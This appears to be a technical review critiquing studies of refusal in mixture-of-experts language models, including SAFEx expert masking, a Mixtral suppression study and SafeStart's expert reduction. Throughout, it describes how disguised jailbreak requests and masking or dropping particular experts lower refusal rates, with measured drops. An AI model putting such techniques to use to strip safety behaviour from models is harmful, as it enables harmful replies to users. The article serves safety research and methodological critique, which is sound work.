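Because the requests are paired, the researchers could check how many experts the whole procedure would select by chance. For each pair, they could toss a coin to decide whether to swap the "plain" and "disguised" labels, then rerun the sampling, ranking and subtraction. Repeating this a few hundred times would show how many experts to expect when the labels are random. If random labels usually produced ten experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the twelve from the real labels would be close to what chance alone produces.

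### Detecting harm and controlling the response

Lai and colleagues sort the experts into two groups. They reason that experts that recognise harm, which they call detection experts, should run often on both plain and disguised requests, because both are harmful. They expect experts that produce refusals, which they call control experts, to run often only on plain requests, because the model refuses disguised ones less often.

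Neither definition uses the benign prompts, although the researchers ranked the experts on those too. Adding them would split each group in two:

| Often runs on plain harmful requests | Often runs on disguised requests | Often runs on benign requests | Group in SAFEx | What the expert might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Detection | Process almost any text |
| Yes | Yes | No | Detection | Recognise harm, or handle topics common in harmful requests |
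| Yes | No | Yes | Control | Process plainly worded prompts |
| Yes | No | No | Control | Produce refusals, or handle their wording |

Only the second and fourth rows fit the groups' names. This is a serious gap for the control experts, because Lai and colleagues report that routing on benign requests resembles routing on plain harmful ones. If most of the control experts run just as often on harmless questions about cooking, they belong in the third row.

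The resemblance is even more surprising if the counts include the models' replies. The models refused most of the plain harmful requests and presumably answered most of the benign ones, so the two sets of replies should share little wording. If an expert ranks high on both sets, refusal is probably not the reason.

Another weakness of the comparison with disguised requests is that the models still refused about half of them. An expert that produced refusals would also run on many disguised requests, and might rank high enough there for the method to class it as a detection expert. A better comparison would be between the disguised requests the models refused and those they answered. An expert for plain wording would no longer stand out, because all the requests would be disguised. The kind of disguise could still differ between the two groups, so the researchers would need to balance the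 kinds across them.

### Linear probes on the detection experts

To check that the detection experts recognise harm, Lai and colleagues train a linear probe on each one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from a network's internal numbers. Here it takes the expert's output averaged over the tokens of a prompt, $\bar{h}$, and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful:

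$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from labelled prompts, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers collected these prompts separately from those used to find the experts, and tested the probes on a held-out set. For comparison, they trained probes on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. In every model, the probes on the detection experts had higher accuracy, precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful), recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags) and F1.

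The outputs of the detection experts therefore contain information that separates the harmful test prompts from the benign ones. But harmful and benign prompts tend to differ in topic, so a probe can score well by detecting the topic. A harder test would include harmless questions on the same topics, such as how banks catch fraud.

An expert may also just pass on a difference between harmful and benign prompts that earlier layers have already made easy to read in its input vector $h$. A probe on $h$ would show whether the expert adds anything.

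The random experts are a weak baseline too. Lai and colleagues chose the detection experts because they run often, whereas a random expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on 6.25% of tokens on average, or about two tokens in a 30-token prompt. If the average covers only the tokens that the router sends to an expert, the random experts' probes would draw on far fewer tokens. The comparison would be fairer with random experts that run as often as the detection experts, and with more than five of them.

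Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information. The researchers would have to test this by masking the detection experts, as they did with the control experts. If the model refuses because it has detected harm, masking those experts should also make it refuse less often.

Lai and colleagues probed the detection experts but did not report the effect of masking them, and masked the control experts but did not report how well a probe could detect harm from their outputs. The division of labour would be much more convincing if they had reported both tests for both groups. If a probe detected harm just as well from the control experts' outputs, or masking each group lowered refusal by the same amount, there would be little reason to think that the two groups have different roles.

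### Refusal after masking

The masking test includes two models not yet introduced in this report. Qwen1.5-MoE is an earlier model from Alibaba with 14.3 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-MoE is an early model from DeepSeek with 16.4 billion. The last column gives the intact models' refusal rates on disguised requests.

| Model | Pairs masked | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | After as a share of before | Disguised requests, nothing masked |
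|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 76% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 74% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 76% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 72% | 47.0% |

Sampling error can't explain falls of this size. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that the test used 500 prompts. The margin of error on the fall for Qwen3-30B-A3B would then be about 4.5 percentage points.

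The intervention is also small. SAFEx masks 12 experts, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues suppressed 500 in the same model to change its context faithfulness. Even if each of the 12 normally ran on half of all tokens, masking them would replace, on average, only 6 of the 384 expert selections made for each token.

Still, about three-quarters of the refusals remain in every model. Lai and colleagues conclude that the models' safety depends disproportionately on a few experts. That is true on average, since masking 0.2% of the pairs removes nearly a quarter of the refusals in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but most refusals still occur without these experts. Shared experts, which the masking leaves running, can't be the general explanation for the remaining refusals, because about the same share remains in the models that have shared experts (Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE) as in those that don't (Qwen3-30B-A3B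 and Mixtral).

Four very different models lost surprisingly similar amounts, between 19.6 and 22.4 points. One possible reason is that the test includes borderline requests, perhaps a fifth of the total, that a model stops refusing after even a slight disturbance. If so, every model should stop refusing the same requests, and masking other frequently used experts should have the same effect. The researchers could check the first prediction using the replies they already have.

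Lai and colleagues also suggest that disguises work by sending tokens to different experts. If disguises worked only by avoiding the control experts, masking those experts on a plain request should lower refusal as much as disguising the request does. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking lowered refusal by 22.0 points and disguise by 48.4, so the control experts could explain at most 45% of the effect of disguise, assuming that their contribution adds to that of other causes. In Mixtral, they could explain up to 82%. The true shares could be lower, because masking and disguise may lower refusal for unrelated reasons.

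The paper says that disrupting these experts "at the single-expert level" seriously compromises safety, but it reports results only for whole groups. Mixtral's group of two comes closest to a single expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the twelve experts could cause the entire fall in refusals, or all of them could contribute a little. Masking each expert alone, and then all but one, would show which.

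### Masking without stability selection

The researchers repeated the masking in Qwen3-30B-A3B with 15 experts chosen without stability selection. Refusal fell from 93.6% to 86.6%, a drop of 7 points, compared with 22 points when they masked the 12 experts chosen with stability selection.

Lai and colleagues present this comparison as evidence for their selection method, but it also serves as a rough control. The 15 experts were also chosen by ranking how often experts run, so they probably run often, yet masking them lowered refusal much less. This counts against the idea that masking any dozen frequently used experts would lower refusal by 22 points. However, it is only one comparison, and some experts may be on both lists.

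The result also depends heavily on which experts are selected for masking. The simpler version alone would have suggested that Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusals barely depend on a small group of experts. Neither 7 nor 22 points is likely to be the largest drop that masking a dozen experts can produce, because the experts were selected by how often they run, without testing the effect of removing them. Later attack papers such as *GateBreaker* report larger drops in refusal.

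### Refusal experts or experts for plain prompts?

The masking test compares the masked model only with the intact one. It has no control that masks random experts, although Lai and colleagues used random experts as a baseline for the probes. It also measures only refusal, so general damage to the model could account for part of the fall in refusal.

The NeurIPS 2025 version doesn't appear to close either gap. Its abstract repeats the result for 12 experts and calls it a 22% reduction, but the rate fell by 22 percentage points, or 23.5% of its original value. In their conference slides, Lai and colleagues describe masking as a test of whether the experts "causally enforce safety alignment", but they mention random experts only in connection with the probes.

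*MESA*, an ICML 2026 paper about spreading safety over more experts, does test random masking. It disables either random experts or the 5 or 10 most safety-critical ones, and reports that its model withstood masking better than the original. The useful comparison for SAFEx's claim is between random and targeted masking within the original model.

As with SteerMoE, the random experts would have to match the masked ones in layer and frequency of use. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, twelve experts with average use account for fewer than one of the 384 expert selections per token on average, so masking them might have no effect because it changes so little.

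Even that control wouldn't rule out the possibility that the control experts handle plain prompts in general, because a random set might contain few experts that do. The researchers could use the benign ranking to split the 12 control experts into those that also run often on benign requests and those that don't, then mask each group separately. If refusal fell mainly when the first group was masked, those experts would be serving plain prompts in general, and masking them should also make the model worse at harmless questions. If refusal fell mainly when the second group was masked, and harmless questions were unaffected, the name "control experts" would be much better justified.

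An expert that runs on benign prompts can still contribute to refusal. A model may well need its general language experts to understand that a request is harmful. In that case, the masking result would still hold, and only the claim that these experts specialise in refusing would be false.

Fang (2026), in *路由即对齐* ("Routing Is Alignment"), a self-published paper on the same model, reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B routes harmful and benign prompts differently. The entropy of its expert choices, a measure of how widely they spread, was 5.67 bits on harmful prompts and 6.08 on benign ones, equivalent to spreading evenly over about 51 and 68 of a layer's 128 experts. This seems to conflict with the resemblance that Lai and colleagues describe, but they compared only the most frequently used experts, which could be largely the same even if the overall distributions differ.

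Fang found no identifiable safety experts and argues that the model's safety lies in the router instead, because choosing experts at random cut refusals from 100% to 8.4%. But random routing sends almost every token to experts the router would not normally choose for it, which probably damages much more than refusal. The result is weak evidence about where refusal comes from unless the model could still write sensible replies.

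The two papers also disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to jailbreak than dense ones. Under disguised requests, refusal fell by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 in the dense Qwen3-32B. Lai and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that the mixture-of-experts model depends on a few experts. However, the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token. Fang compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, which is much closer in parameters per token, and found the mixture-of-experts model harder to jailbreak. One type of attack succeeded 6.9% of the time on the mixture-of-experts model, compared with 17.7% on the dense model, and another succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 44.0%. These comparisons therefore don't clearly support the idea that routing makes refusal fragile.

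Much of refusal may not depend on the experts' specialisation. Marbut, Olson and Wheeler (2026) studied three open mixture-of-experts models in *Expert-Aware Refusal Steering* and found that the internal signals of refusal differ from the patterns of expert routing, which suggests that attention plays a substantial part. This would help explain why so many refusals survive the masking. Backup experts would explain it too, but then masking further experts should have a larger effect after the first 12 are masked than before. If refusal depends mostly on attention, the effect should be about the same in both cases.

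## Mixtral: when routing frequency is a poor guide to effect

In the SAFEx experiments, masking two Mixtral experts that run often on plainly worded harmful requests cut refusals by 19.6 points. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) suppressed five experts that run more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, and refusals also fell. If both results hold, we can't predict the effect of suppressing an expert from the kind of prompt it runs on more often.

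The study is a small project for a network security course at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, and its results are too noisy to settle much about Mixtral. It is still useful because it ranks the same experts in two ways and reports enough counts for readers to check its conclusions.

### Selection scores and gradient scores

Siddiky ran ten benign and ten harmful prompts through Mixtral. An expert's selection score is its share of all selections in its layer. Mixtral runs two experts per token, so an expert that runs on 40% of tokens has a score of 0.20.

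The gradient score instead measures how sensitive the loss is to an expert's router weights. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and a gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if a parameter changed slightly. For each expert, Siddiky averaged the absolute values of the gradients for its router weights.

The table shows how many of the 256 layer-expert pairs it takes to cover 80% of the total score. If all pairs scored the same, it would take 205.

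| Score | Prompts | Average for single prompts | After averaging the ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Benign | 151.1 | 176 |
| Selection | Harmful | 154.3 | 174 |
| Gradient | Benign | 52.0 | 94 |
| Gradient | Harmful | 57.9 | 92 |

Selection scores are spread broadly and gradient scores are concentrated, partly because of how Siddiky defined them. The selection scores in each layer add up to 1, and no expert can score above 0.5, because the two experts that run on a token are always different. The total over 32 layers is 32, so covering 80% of it takes at least 52 layer-expert pairs, even if the router sends every token in a layer to the same two experts. The gradient score has no such minimum, and a few layers can hold most of the total. In the benign group, the highest gradient score in a layer rose about 93-fold from the first layer to the last.

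Averaging the prompts also raised the gradient figure for benign prompts from 52 to 94. The most sensitive pairs therefore differ a good deal from prompt to prompt, so a ranking based on ten prompts depends on which ten are used.

It's tempting to read the gradient score as the more causal of the two, but it answers a narrow question. Suppose the router sends a token to experts A and B. Using the notation from the description of the layer, the loss $L$ changes with A's router score at the rate

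$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_A} = g_A\, g_B \,\big(\nabla_y L \cdot (E_A(h) - E_B(h))\big)$$

where $\nabla_y L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The rate for B has the same size and the opposite sign. The gradient therefore measures what would happen if a little weight moved from B to A. It is zero if A and B produce the same output, even if the model badly needs that output. It can also be small when one expert dominates: the product $g_A g_B$ is 0.25 when the weights are equal, but only 0.0475 when A has a weight of 0.95 and supplies nearly all of the output. And the loss concerns how well the model predicts the text, which is a different thing from whether it refuses.

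Siddiky then compared the scores on benign and harmful prompts. On the selection score, 22 pairs were clearly higher for benign prompts, 18 were clearly higher for harmful prompts, and 216 showed no clear difference. On the gradient score, the counts were 6, 5 and 245. When the pairs were ranked by gradient score for each group separately, the two top tens shared eight pairs, so most of the pairs the loss is most sensitive to have no particular connection with harm.

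The cut-offs are loose. Siddiky set them after looking at the scores and chose values that isolated a small number of experts. Selection required the averages to differ by 0.05, which corresponds to a risk difference of 0.10. Two unusual prompts out of ten, each scoring 0.25 higher than the rest, are enough to shift an average by 0.05.

### A baseline that moves as much as the effect

For the suppression test, Siddiky suppressed the five pairs on each list that most favoured benign prompts, one list at a time, and gave the model 100 harmful prompts. A reply counted as restricted if the model refused or otherwise did not meaningfully comply.

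| Replies out of 100 | Set chosen by selection | Set chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, intact model | 24 | 34 |
| Restricted, experts suppressed | 14 | 22 |
| Changed from restricted to unrestricted | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from unrestricted to restricted | 8 | 3 |

Restricted replies fell by 10 with one set of experts suppressed and by 12 with the other. But the two figures for the intact model also differ by 10. Siddiky notes that they come from separate runs and that the comparison needs caution.

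Which set looks more important depends on the baseline. Siddiky finds a larger relative reduction for the selection set than for the gradient set, at 41.7% against 35.3%, although the absolute reduction is smaller. If both runs used the same prompts, one could average the two baselines to get 29, and the reductions would then be 15 for the selection set and 7 for the gradient set.

Comparing each prompt with itself, within one run, gives a fairer test. If suppression did nothing and labels changed only by chance, a change in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as the selection set's 18 to 8 would then occur about 8% of the time, which is weak evidence of an effect. A split at least as uneven as the gradient set's 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time, which is decent evidence. This calculation doesn't account for anything that shifts a whole condition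 at once, such as a person labeling replies more strictly on one day than on another.

Labels often change by chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four dense models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and varied the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Across 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the label changed across five seeds for 13% to 24% of prompts. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely word, 5% to 12% still changed. Larsen attributes these last changes to tiny differences in hardware rounding and to inconsistency in the language model that assigned the labels.

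In Siddiky's test, 26 of the 100 labels changed with one set and 18 with the other. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because two runs give a label fewer chances to change than five do, and Larsen also counted changes between partial and full compliance. But Larsen's models refused 79% to 93% of the time and were less consistent on the prompts they answered more often. Mixtral answered most of Siddiky's prompts, so its labels might be even less stable than those in Larsen's study.

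How often the intact Mixtral refuses also depends on the setup. It refused 70.8% of the plain harmful requests in the SAFEx test. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that it fully answered 46% of 100 harmful prompts given without a safety instruction, but only 8% or 6% when one of two safety instructions came first. A difference in instructions between two runs could easily outweigh the effect of ablating five experts.

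The easiest remedy is to run the intact model several times on the same prompts and count the changes in each direction. A fall of ten refusals after suppression would mean very little if two intact runs regularly differed by ten, but Siddiky's results would look much stronger if the runs differed by only two or three.

### Suppressing the "benign" experts

SteerMoE suppresses the experts linked to one behaviour to strengthen the opposite one. By that logic, suppressing the experts that favour benign prompts should have made Mixtral refuse more, but suppressing either set made it refuse less.

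General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in restricted replies. Nonsensical replies count as restricted, so damage should have produced more of them. Instead, more replies gave substantial help with the harmful request, which a badly damaged model can't do.

A more ordinary explanation is that an expert can be used more on benign prompts and still run often on harmful ones. An expert with average scores of 0.20 on benign prompts and 0.14 on harmful ones would pass the cut-offs and be labelled "benign-dominant", yet it would run on 28% of the tokens in harmful prompts. The label means only that the expert's share is larger on benign prompts, so its contribution on harmful prompts could well support refusal.

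The contrast also compares expert activity on two kinds of prompt, although the test measures whether Mixtral refuses or complies. Intact Mixtral complied with 76 of the 100 harmful requests in one run and 66 in the other. If the ten harmful prompts used for the ranking were similar, Mixtral probably complied with most of them, so an expert's being more active on harmful prompts was a poor sign that it was more active during refusals.

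Substitution could produce the same result, if refusals fell because of what the replacement experts added.

Alternatively, almost any disturbance of this kind may lower Mixtral's refusals. The SAFEx researchers picked experts used heavily on plain harmful requests, Siddiky picked experts used less on harmful prompts, and refusals fell in both cases. Siddiky could have run two obvious controls, suppressing random sets of five pairs and suppressing the pairs that favoured harmful prompts, but reports neither. If suppressing the pairs that favoured harmful prompts also lowered refusals by about ten, the ranking would not be evidence about the experts' roles. If it raised refusals, the direction of the ranking would matter, but the experts used less on harmful prompts would be the ones supporting refusal.

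Siddiky concludes that safety in Mixtral is spread out rather than dependent on one small, fixed set of experts. The results fit this conclusion, since 6 and 19 of the prompts stayed restricted under suppression. But with 100 prompts and no control, a spread-out mechanism would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### Routing follows the topic

Ten harmful prompts and ten benign ones inevitably differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so an expert that handles computing terms, for example, could be mistaken for one that handles harmful content.

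This confound is built into the router. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Anything that changes the vectors can therefore change the routing, including a request's topic, wording, language or intent, and the router does not process harm separately from these.

*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing changes much more with the topic of a request than with whether the request is harmful or the model refuses it. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same comparisons, but the two papers share four authors, so this isn't independent confirmation. In one comparison, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same topic and sentence structure. On a measure of distance between routing probabilities, the matched requests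 differed by 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for random pairs of requests from the same group.

So the difference in routing between matched requests was still over two-fifths of that between unrelated ones. Harmful intent may explain some of this difference, but swapping "destroy" for "create" also changes the vocabulary, which affects routing on its own.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compares the neurons inside OLMoE's experts that a scoring method picks out for different subject areas. The overlap between subjects was 24% over all tokens and 48% over only the tokens that occur in every subject. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain part of the gap between subjects. The rest remains even when the tokens are the same, so the surrounding text matters too.

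A study like Siddiky's could avoid much of the problem by rewriting each harmful prompt as a harmless one on the same topic. Shuffling the labels, as suggested for SAFEx, would also work on the existing data, since 20 prompts can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways. If random divisions typically gave 40 pairs that "favour" a group, the selection ranking would not be evidence that routing depends on harm.

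### How often an expert runs and what it adds

Even with perfectly matched prompts, a count records only which experts ran. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, work out what else matters when an expert disappears. Apart from the effects of substitution, the layer loses $g_i E_i(h)$, the expert's output times its gating weight, on each token that used expert $i$. They measure this loss as

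$$D_i = \sum_{t\,:\,i \in T_t} g_{i,t}\,\lVert E_i(h_t)\rVert$$

where $T_t$ is the set of experts that ran on token $t$ and $\lVert E_i(h_t)\rVert$ is the length of the output vector, a measure of how strongly the expert changes the model's state. Selection frequency is the same sum with the gating weight and the length both set to 1.

Setting the weights and output lengths to 1 can reverse a ranking. Suppose that over 1,000 tokens, expert A runs 400 times with an average weight of 0.3 and outputs of length 1, while expert B runs 50 times with a weight of 0.7 and outputs of length 10. A runs eight times as often, but its total is 120 and B's is 350. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) averages weight times length over only the tokens on which an expert runs. The scores are then 0.3 for A and 7 for B, and frequency no longer affects them.

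Counting also doesn't show how narrowly an expert was selected. An expert that scores 0.01 above the next one counts as much as one that scores 3 above it. *RouterInterp* (2026) records the margin between an expert's router score and the score it needed to be selected.

Liu and colleagues' formula predicts local damage well. In four models, they compared the experts it ranked lowest with those ranked lowest by the full change in the layer's output, including the effect of the replacement. The two lists usually shared at least about 95% of their experts, and never less than about 85%. Liu and colleagues also found that frequency is the main reason such rankings change with the text. Without frequency, the lists from general text, code and mathematics agreed much more closely. An expert's frequency therefore depends partly on the texts a researcher uses.

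But refusal also depends on the direction of an expert's output, which the formula ignores. Two experts can have identical frequencies, weights and output lengths, yet one may make "I'm sorry" more likely and the other less likely, so suppressing them would have opposite effects. Herbst and colleagues allow for this by measuring an expert's specialisation twice, once from the tokens the router sends to it and once from the words its output makes more likely. For example, an expert that receives mostly chemical terms may mainly promote closing brackets. The second measure is more relevant to refusal.

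Routing choices do matter a great deal as a whole. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that runs eight experts per token, keeping the router's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity by about 50%, while choosing eight experts at random raised it by 1,667%. This shows that the router picks good sets of experts, but not that the experts it picks most often matter most.

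Some evidence supports routing frequency as a guide. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) reports that, across several models, it was effective for identifying which experts a model can do without. *What Gets Activated* includes a counterexample from Mixtral itself. It compares two groups of experts, one chosen mainly by how often and how decisively the router selects them for a task, and the other by how much the model's predictions change when their router scores are disturbed. Lowering the second group's scores did more harm to sentiment classification in DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. In Mixtral, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 43.1% with the experts chosen by use and to 44.1% with those chosen by effect, so usage was at least as good a guide. However, neither group was compared with randomly chosen experts.

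Engmann and colleagues found that usage statistics failed to predict the effect of removing experts in three other models, but they leave open whether such statistics work better in Mixtral. Their models run 7% to 12.5% of the routed experts in a layer on each token, while Mixtral runs 25%, so it may have less redundancy to mask an expert's effect. They also tried ranking experts by their gating weight on the exact token being tested. This predicted the effect of removal in only one of the 15 layers they tested, the last layer of OLMoE, and only weakly (0.23 standard deviations).

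### Do routing differences find the refusal signal?

Marbut and colleagues tested the link between routing and refusal more directly, in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. They compared 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and selected the experts whose rate of being the router's first choice differed most between the two groups. They then tested whether a signal from those experts' outputs could be used to change refusal, and whether it had more effect than a signal from randomly chosen other experts. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that the model answered when the researchers used one expert's signal.

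| Model | Safety instruction | Experts picked by routing | Random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Short | 20% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Long | 19% | 13% |
| Mixtral | None | 25% | 23% |
| Mixtral | Short | 4% | 21% |
| Mixtral | Long | 6% | 13% |
| OLMoE | None | 27% | 28% |
| OLMoE | Short | 33% | 27% |
| OLMoE | Long | 41% | 41% |

In GPT-OSS-20B, picking experts by routing had a statistically significant advantage over picking them at random in all three conditions. It made no significant difference in OLMoE. In Mixtral, the random experts did better on average whenever the model had a safety instruction. The test was only for an advantage of the routing-picked experts, so it couldn't establish whether this reversal was more than chance.

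The size of an expert's routing difference also poorly predicted how much its signal shifted the model towards or away from typical refusal words. The correlation ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 over the nine conditions, and its sign varied even within GPT-OSS-20B and within OLMoE.

Both groups of experts, including the random one, had first passed a screen for signs of an effect, so the random experts do not represent the whole model. The comparison shows whether routing adds anything beyond that screen. Each estimate is also based on short replies to 25 prompts.

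Counting only the router's top-ranked expert also loses information. In GPT-OSS-20B, the first of the four selected experts has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so this count omits roughly three-quarters of what the experts add to the layer's output. When Marbut and colleagues counted all the selected experts, the routing differences were spread over more experts, and much of the apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" disappeared. Even so, GPT-OSS-20B is the only model in which counting just the top-ranked expert worked.

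The routing-picked experts may still matter to refusal despite these results. The intact model may never rely on a usable signal in an expert's output, and suppressing an expert may lower refusal even if its output carries little of that signal. Marbut and colleagues suggest that their counts may have picked out experts that detect harm instead of those that produce the refusal, a division proposed in SAFEx. This is plausible because the counts cover the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Repeating the counts on the model's own replies, with requests on matched topics, would be a fairer test of whether routing can identify the experts that produce refusals.

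## Removing experts for speed and its effect on refusal

Neither the SAFEx researchers nor Siddiky measured how refusal changes when a model loses experts that were not chosen for a link to harm. Engineers routinely remove such experts to save compute or memory. If the resulting models also refuse less, some of the drop in refusal after targeted suppression may come from losing experts in general, not from losing those particular ones.

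*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested how running fewer experts affects refusal in nine open models of 7 to 57 billion parameters. It made little difference when harmful requests were plainly worded. But under a jailbreak prompt that tells the model not to refuse, three of the models gave clearly more harmful replies with fewer experts, although their general ability hardly changed.

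### Why engineers remove experts

For each new token, the graphics processor must read the selected experts' weights from memory. When it handles only a few requests at once, this takes longer than the arithmetic, so engineers save time by lowering $k$, the number of experts selected per token. The layer then drops the lowest-scoring of the experts it would have run. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' main setting keeps about two-thirds of the usual experts. They took it from a study of twelve models by Chen and colleagues, who found that it preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average.

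This setting made six models generate text 15% to 28% faster when they processed eight requests at once. With 128 requests, four of the six were at most 5% faster, because a large batch uses nearly every expert anyway.

Lowering $k$ leaves all the experts in memory, so engineers delete experts permanently to fit a model into less memory. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes an extreme case, cutting a 122-billion-parameter model from 256 experts per layer to 64.

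### Refusal before and after

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave each model 472 harmful requests, both in plain wording and inside jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3, the Meta classifier used in the SteerMoE tests, labelled each reply safe or harmful. A safe reply isn't always a refusal, so the table also gives the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. All figures are percentages, measured before and after lowering $k$.

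| Model | Experts run per token | Harmful replies, plain requests | Harmful replies, jailbreak prompt | Refusals, XSTest | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 46.6 → 65.0 | 97.0 → 95.5 | 58.2 → 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 12.3 → 15.7 | 43.6 → 50.2 | 82.0 → 80.0 | 52.8 → 50.9 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 3.4 → 2.8 | 24.2 → 33.7 | 83.0 → 85.0 | 51.9 → 51.3 |
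| DeepSeek-MoE | 6 → 4 | 18.9 → 18.9 | 37.5 → 36.9 | 82.5 → 79.0 | 45.2 → 43.9 |
| Qwen2-57B | 8 → 6 | 3.6 → 4.0 | 45.3 → 47.7 | 88.0 → 89.5 | 73.1 → 72.9 |
| Ling-lite | 6 → 4 | 8.7 → 9.5 | 41.7 → 42.6 | 47.5 → 51.0 | 69.9 → 68.3 |
| Moonlight | 6 → 4 | 37.3 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 81.6 | 14.5 → 11.0 | 66.9 → 66.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 10.0 → 5.7 | 69.0 → 68.5 | 79.7 → 77.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 6.6 → 5.9 | not given | not given |

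Under the jailbreak prompt, harmful replies rose significantly in the first three models and fell significantly in Moonlight and Qwen3. So removing experts doesn't always weaken refusal. The number removed also affected the size of the rise in OLMoE, which was 9.5 points with six experts, 22.0 with five and 36.0 with four.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, unlike Siddiky, checked how much the baseline varies on its own by rerunning the intact models four times with the prompts in a different order. The rate of harmful replies changed by at most 2.75 points in seven of the models, and by 3.6 points in one rerun of DeepSeek-MoE.

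The classifier somewhat overstates the effect because it often counts vague or partial answers as harmful. Human annotators found a rise of 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with the classifier's 18.4. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite they found a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The jailbreak prompt probably makes the difference because it leaves many refusals close to becoming harmful replies. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues sorted the intact model's refusals by its confidence in the first word. In Qwen1.5-MoE, lowering $k$ turned 70% of the least confident third into harmful replies, but only 13% of the most confident third. It shifted almost all the refusals in the same direction, and those that remained refusals shifted about as far as those that became harmful replies. An intervention can therefore remove many refusals by weakening all of them slightly, without affecting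 anything used only for refusal. This could also explain the similar falls across the four models in SAFEx.

General damage to the model explains the harmful replies less well. Qwen1.5-MoE with its weights stored in 4 bits lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but its rate of harmful replies under the same jailbreak prompt was 8.5 points lower.

### Missing experts or missing weight?

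The first five of the nine models in the table don't rescale gating weights after selecting experts, so dropping an expert also shrinks the layer's output. All five gave significantly more harmful replies under the jailbreak prompt at some reduced number of experts. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3 showed this increase, and only with two experts out of eight, when its score on school mathematics problems had fallen from 92.7% to 3.1%.

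The researchers varied the missing experts and the missing weight one at a time in the three affected models to separate their effects. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful replies under the jailbreak prompt.

| Change to each layer | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the lowest-scoring selected experts | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| Keep every expert, but cut the total weight by the same amount | +4.0 | +8.1 | +4.2 |
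| Drop the experts, but restore the total weight | +12.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Replace the last selected expert with the next in line, at the same weight | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.3 |

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, cutting the weights accounts for the whole effect. The model does just as badly when all the experts run at lower weight, so a rise in harmful replies after dropping some of them could be mistaken for evidence that those experts support refusal. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the missing experts matter much more.

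The last row is closest to suppression, which also brings in the next-ranked expert. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, replacing one expert per layer increased harmful replies, while dropping two and restoring the weight did not. This suggests that the replacement experts cause some of the harm, like expert C in the earlier four-expert example.

These results matter for SAFEx because two of its four models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE, don't rescale expert weights. Masking an expert in those models lowers the total weight, which may account for part of the fall in refusals. But Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral do rescale, and their refusals fell by similar amounts, so lost weight can't explain the fall in all four models.

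### When in a response the experts matter

The SafeStart repair runs the full number of experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then switches to the reduced number. In all three affected models, this brought the rate of harmful replies under the jailbreak prompt back to within 1.3 points of the intact model's rate. At batch sizes of 8 and 32, the repaired models kept at least 85% of the gain in writing speed.

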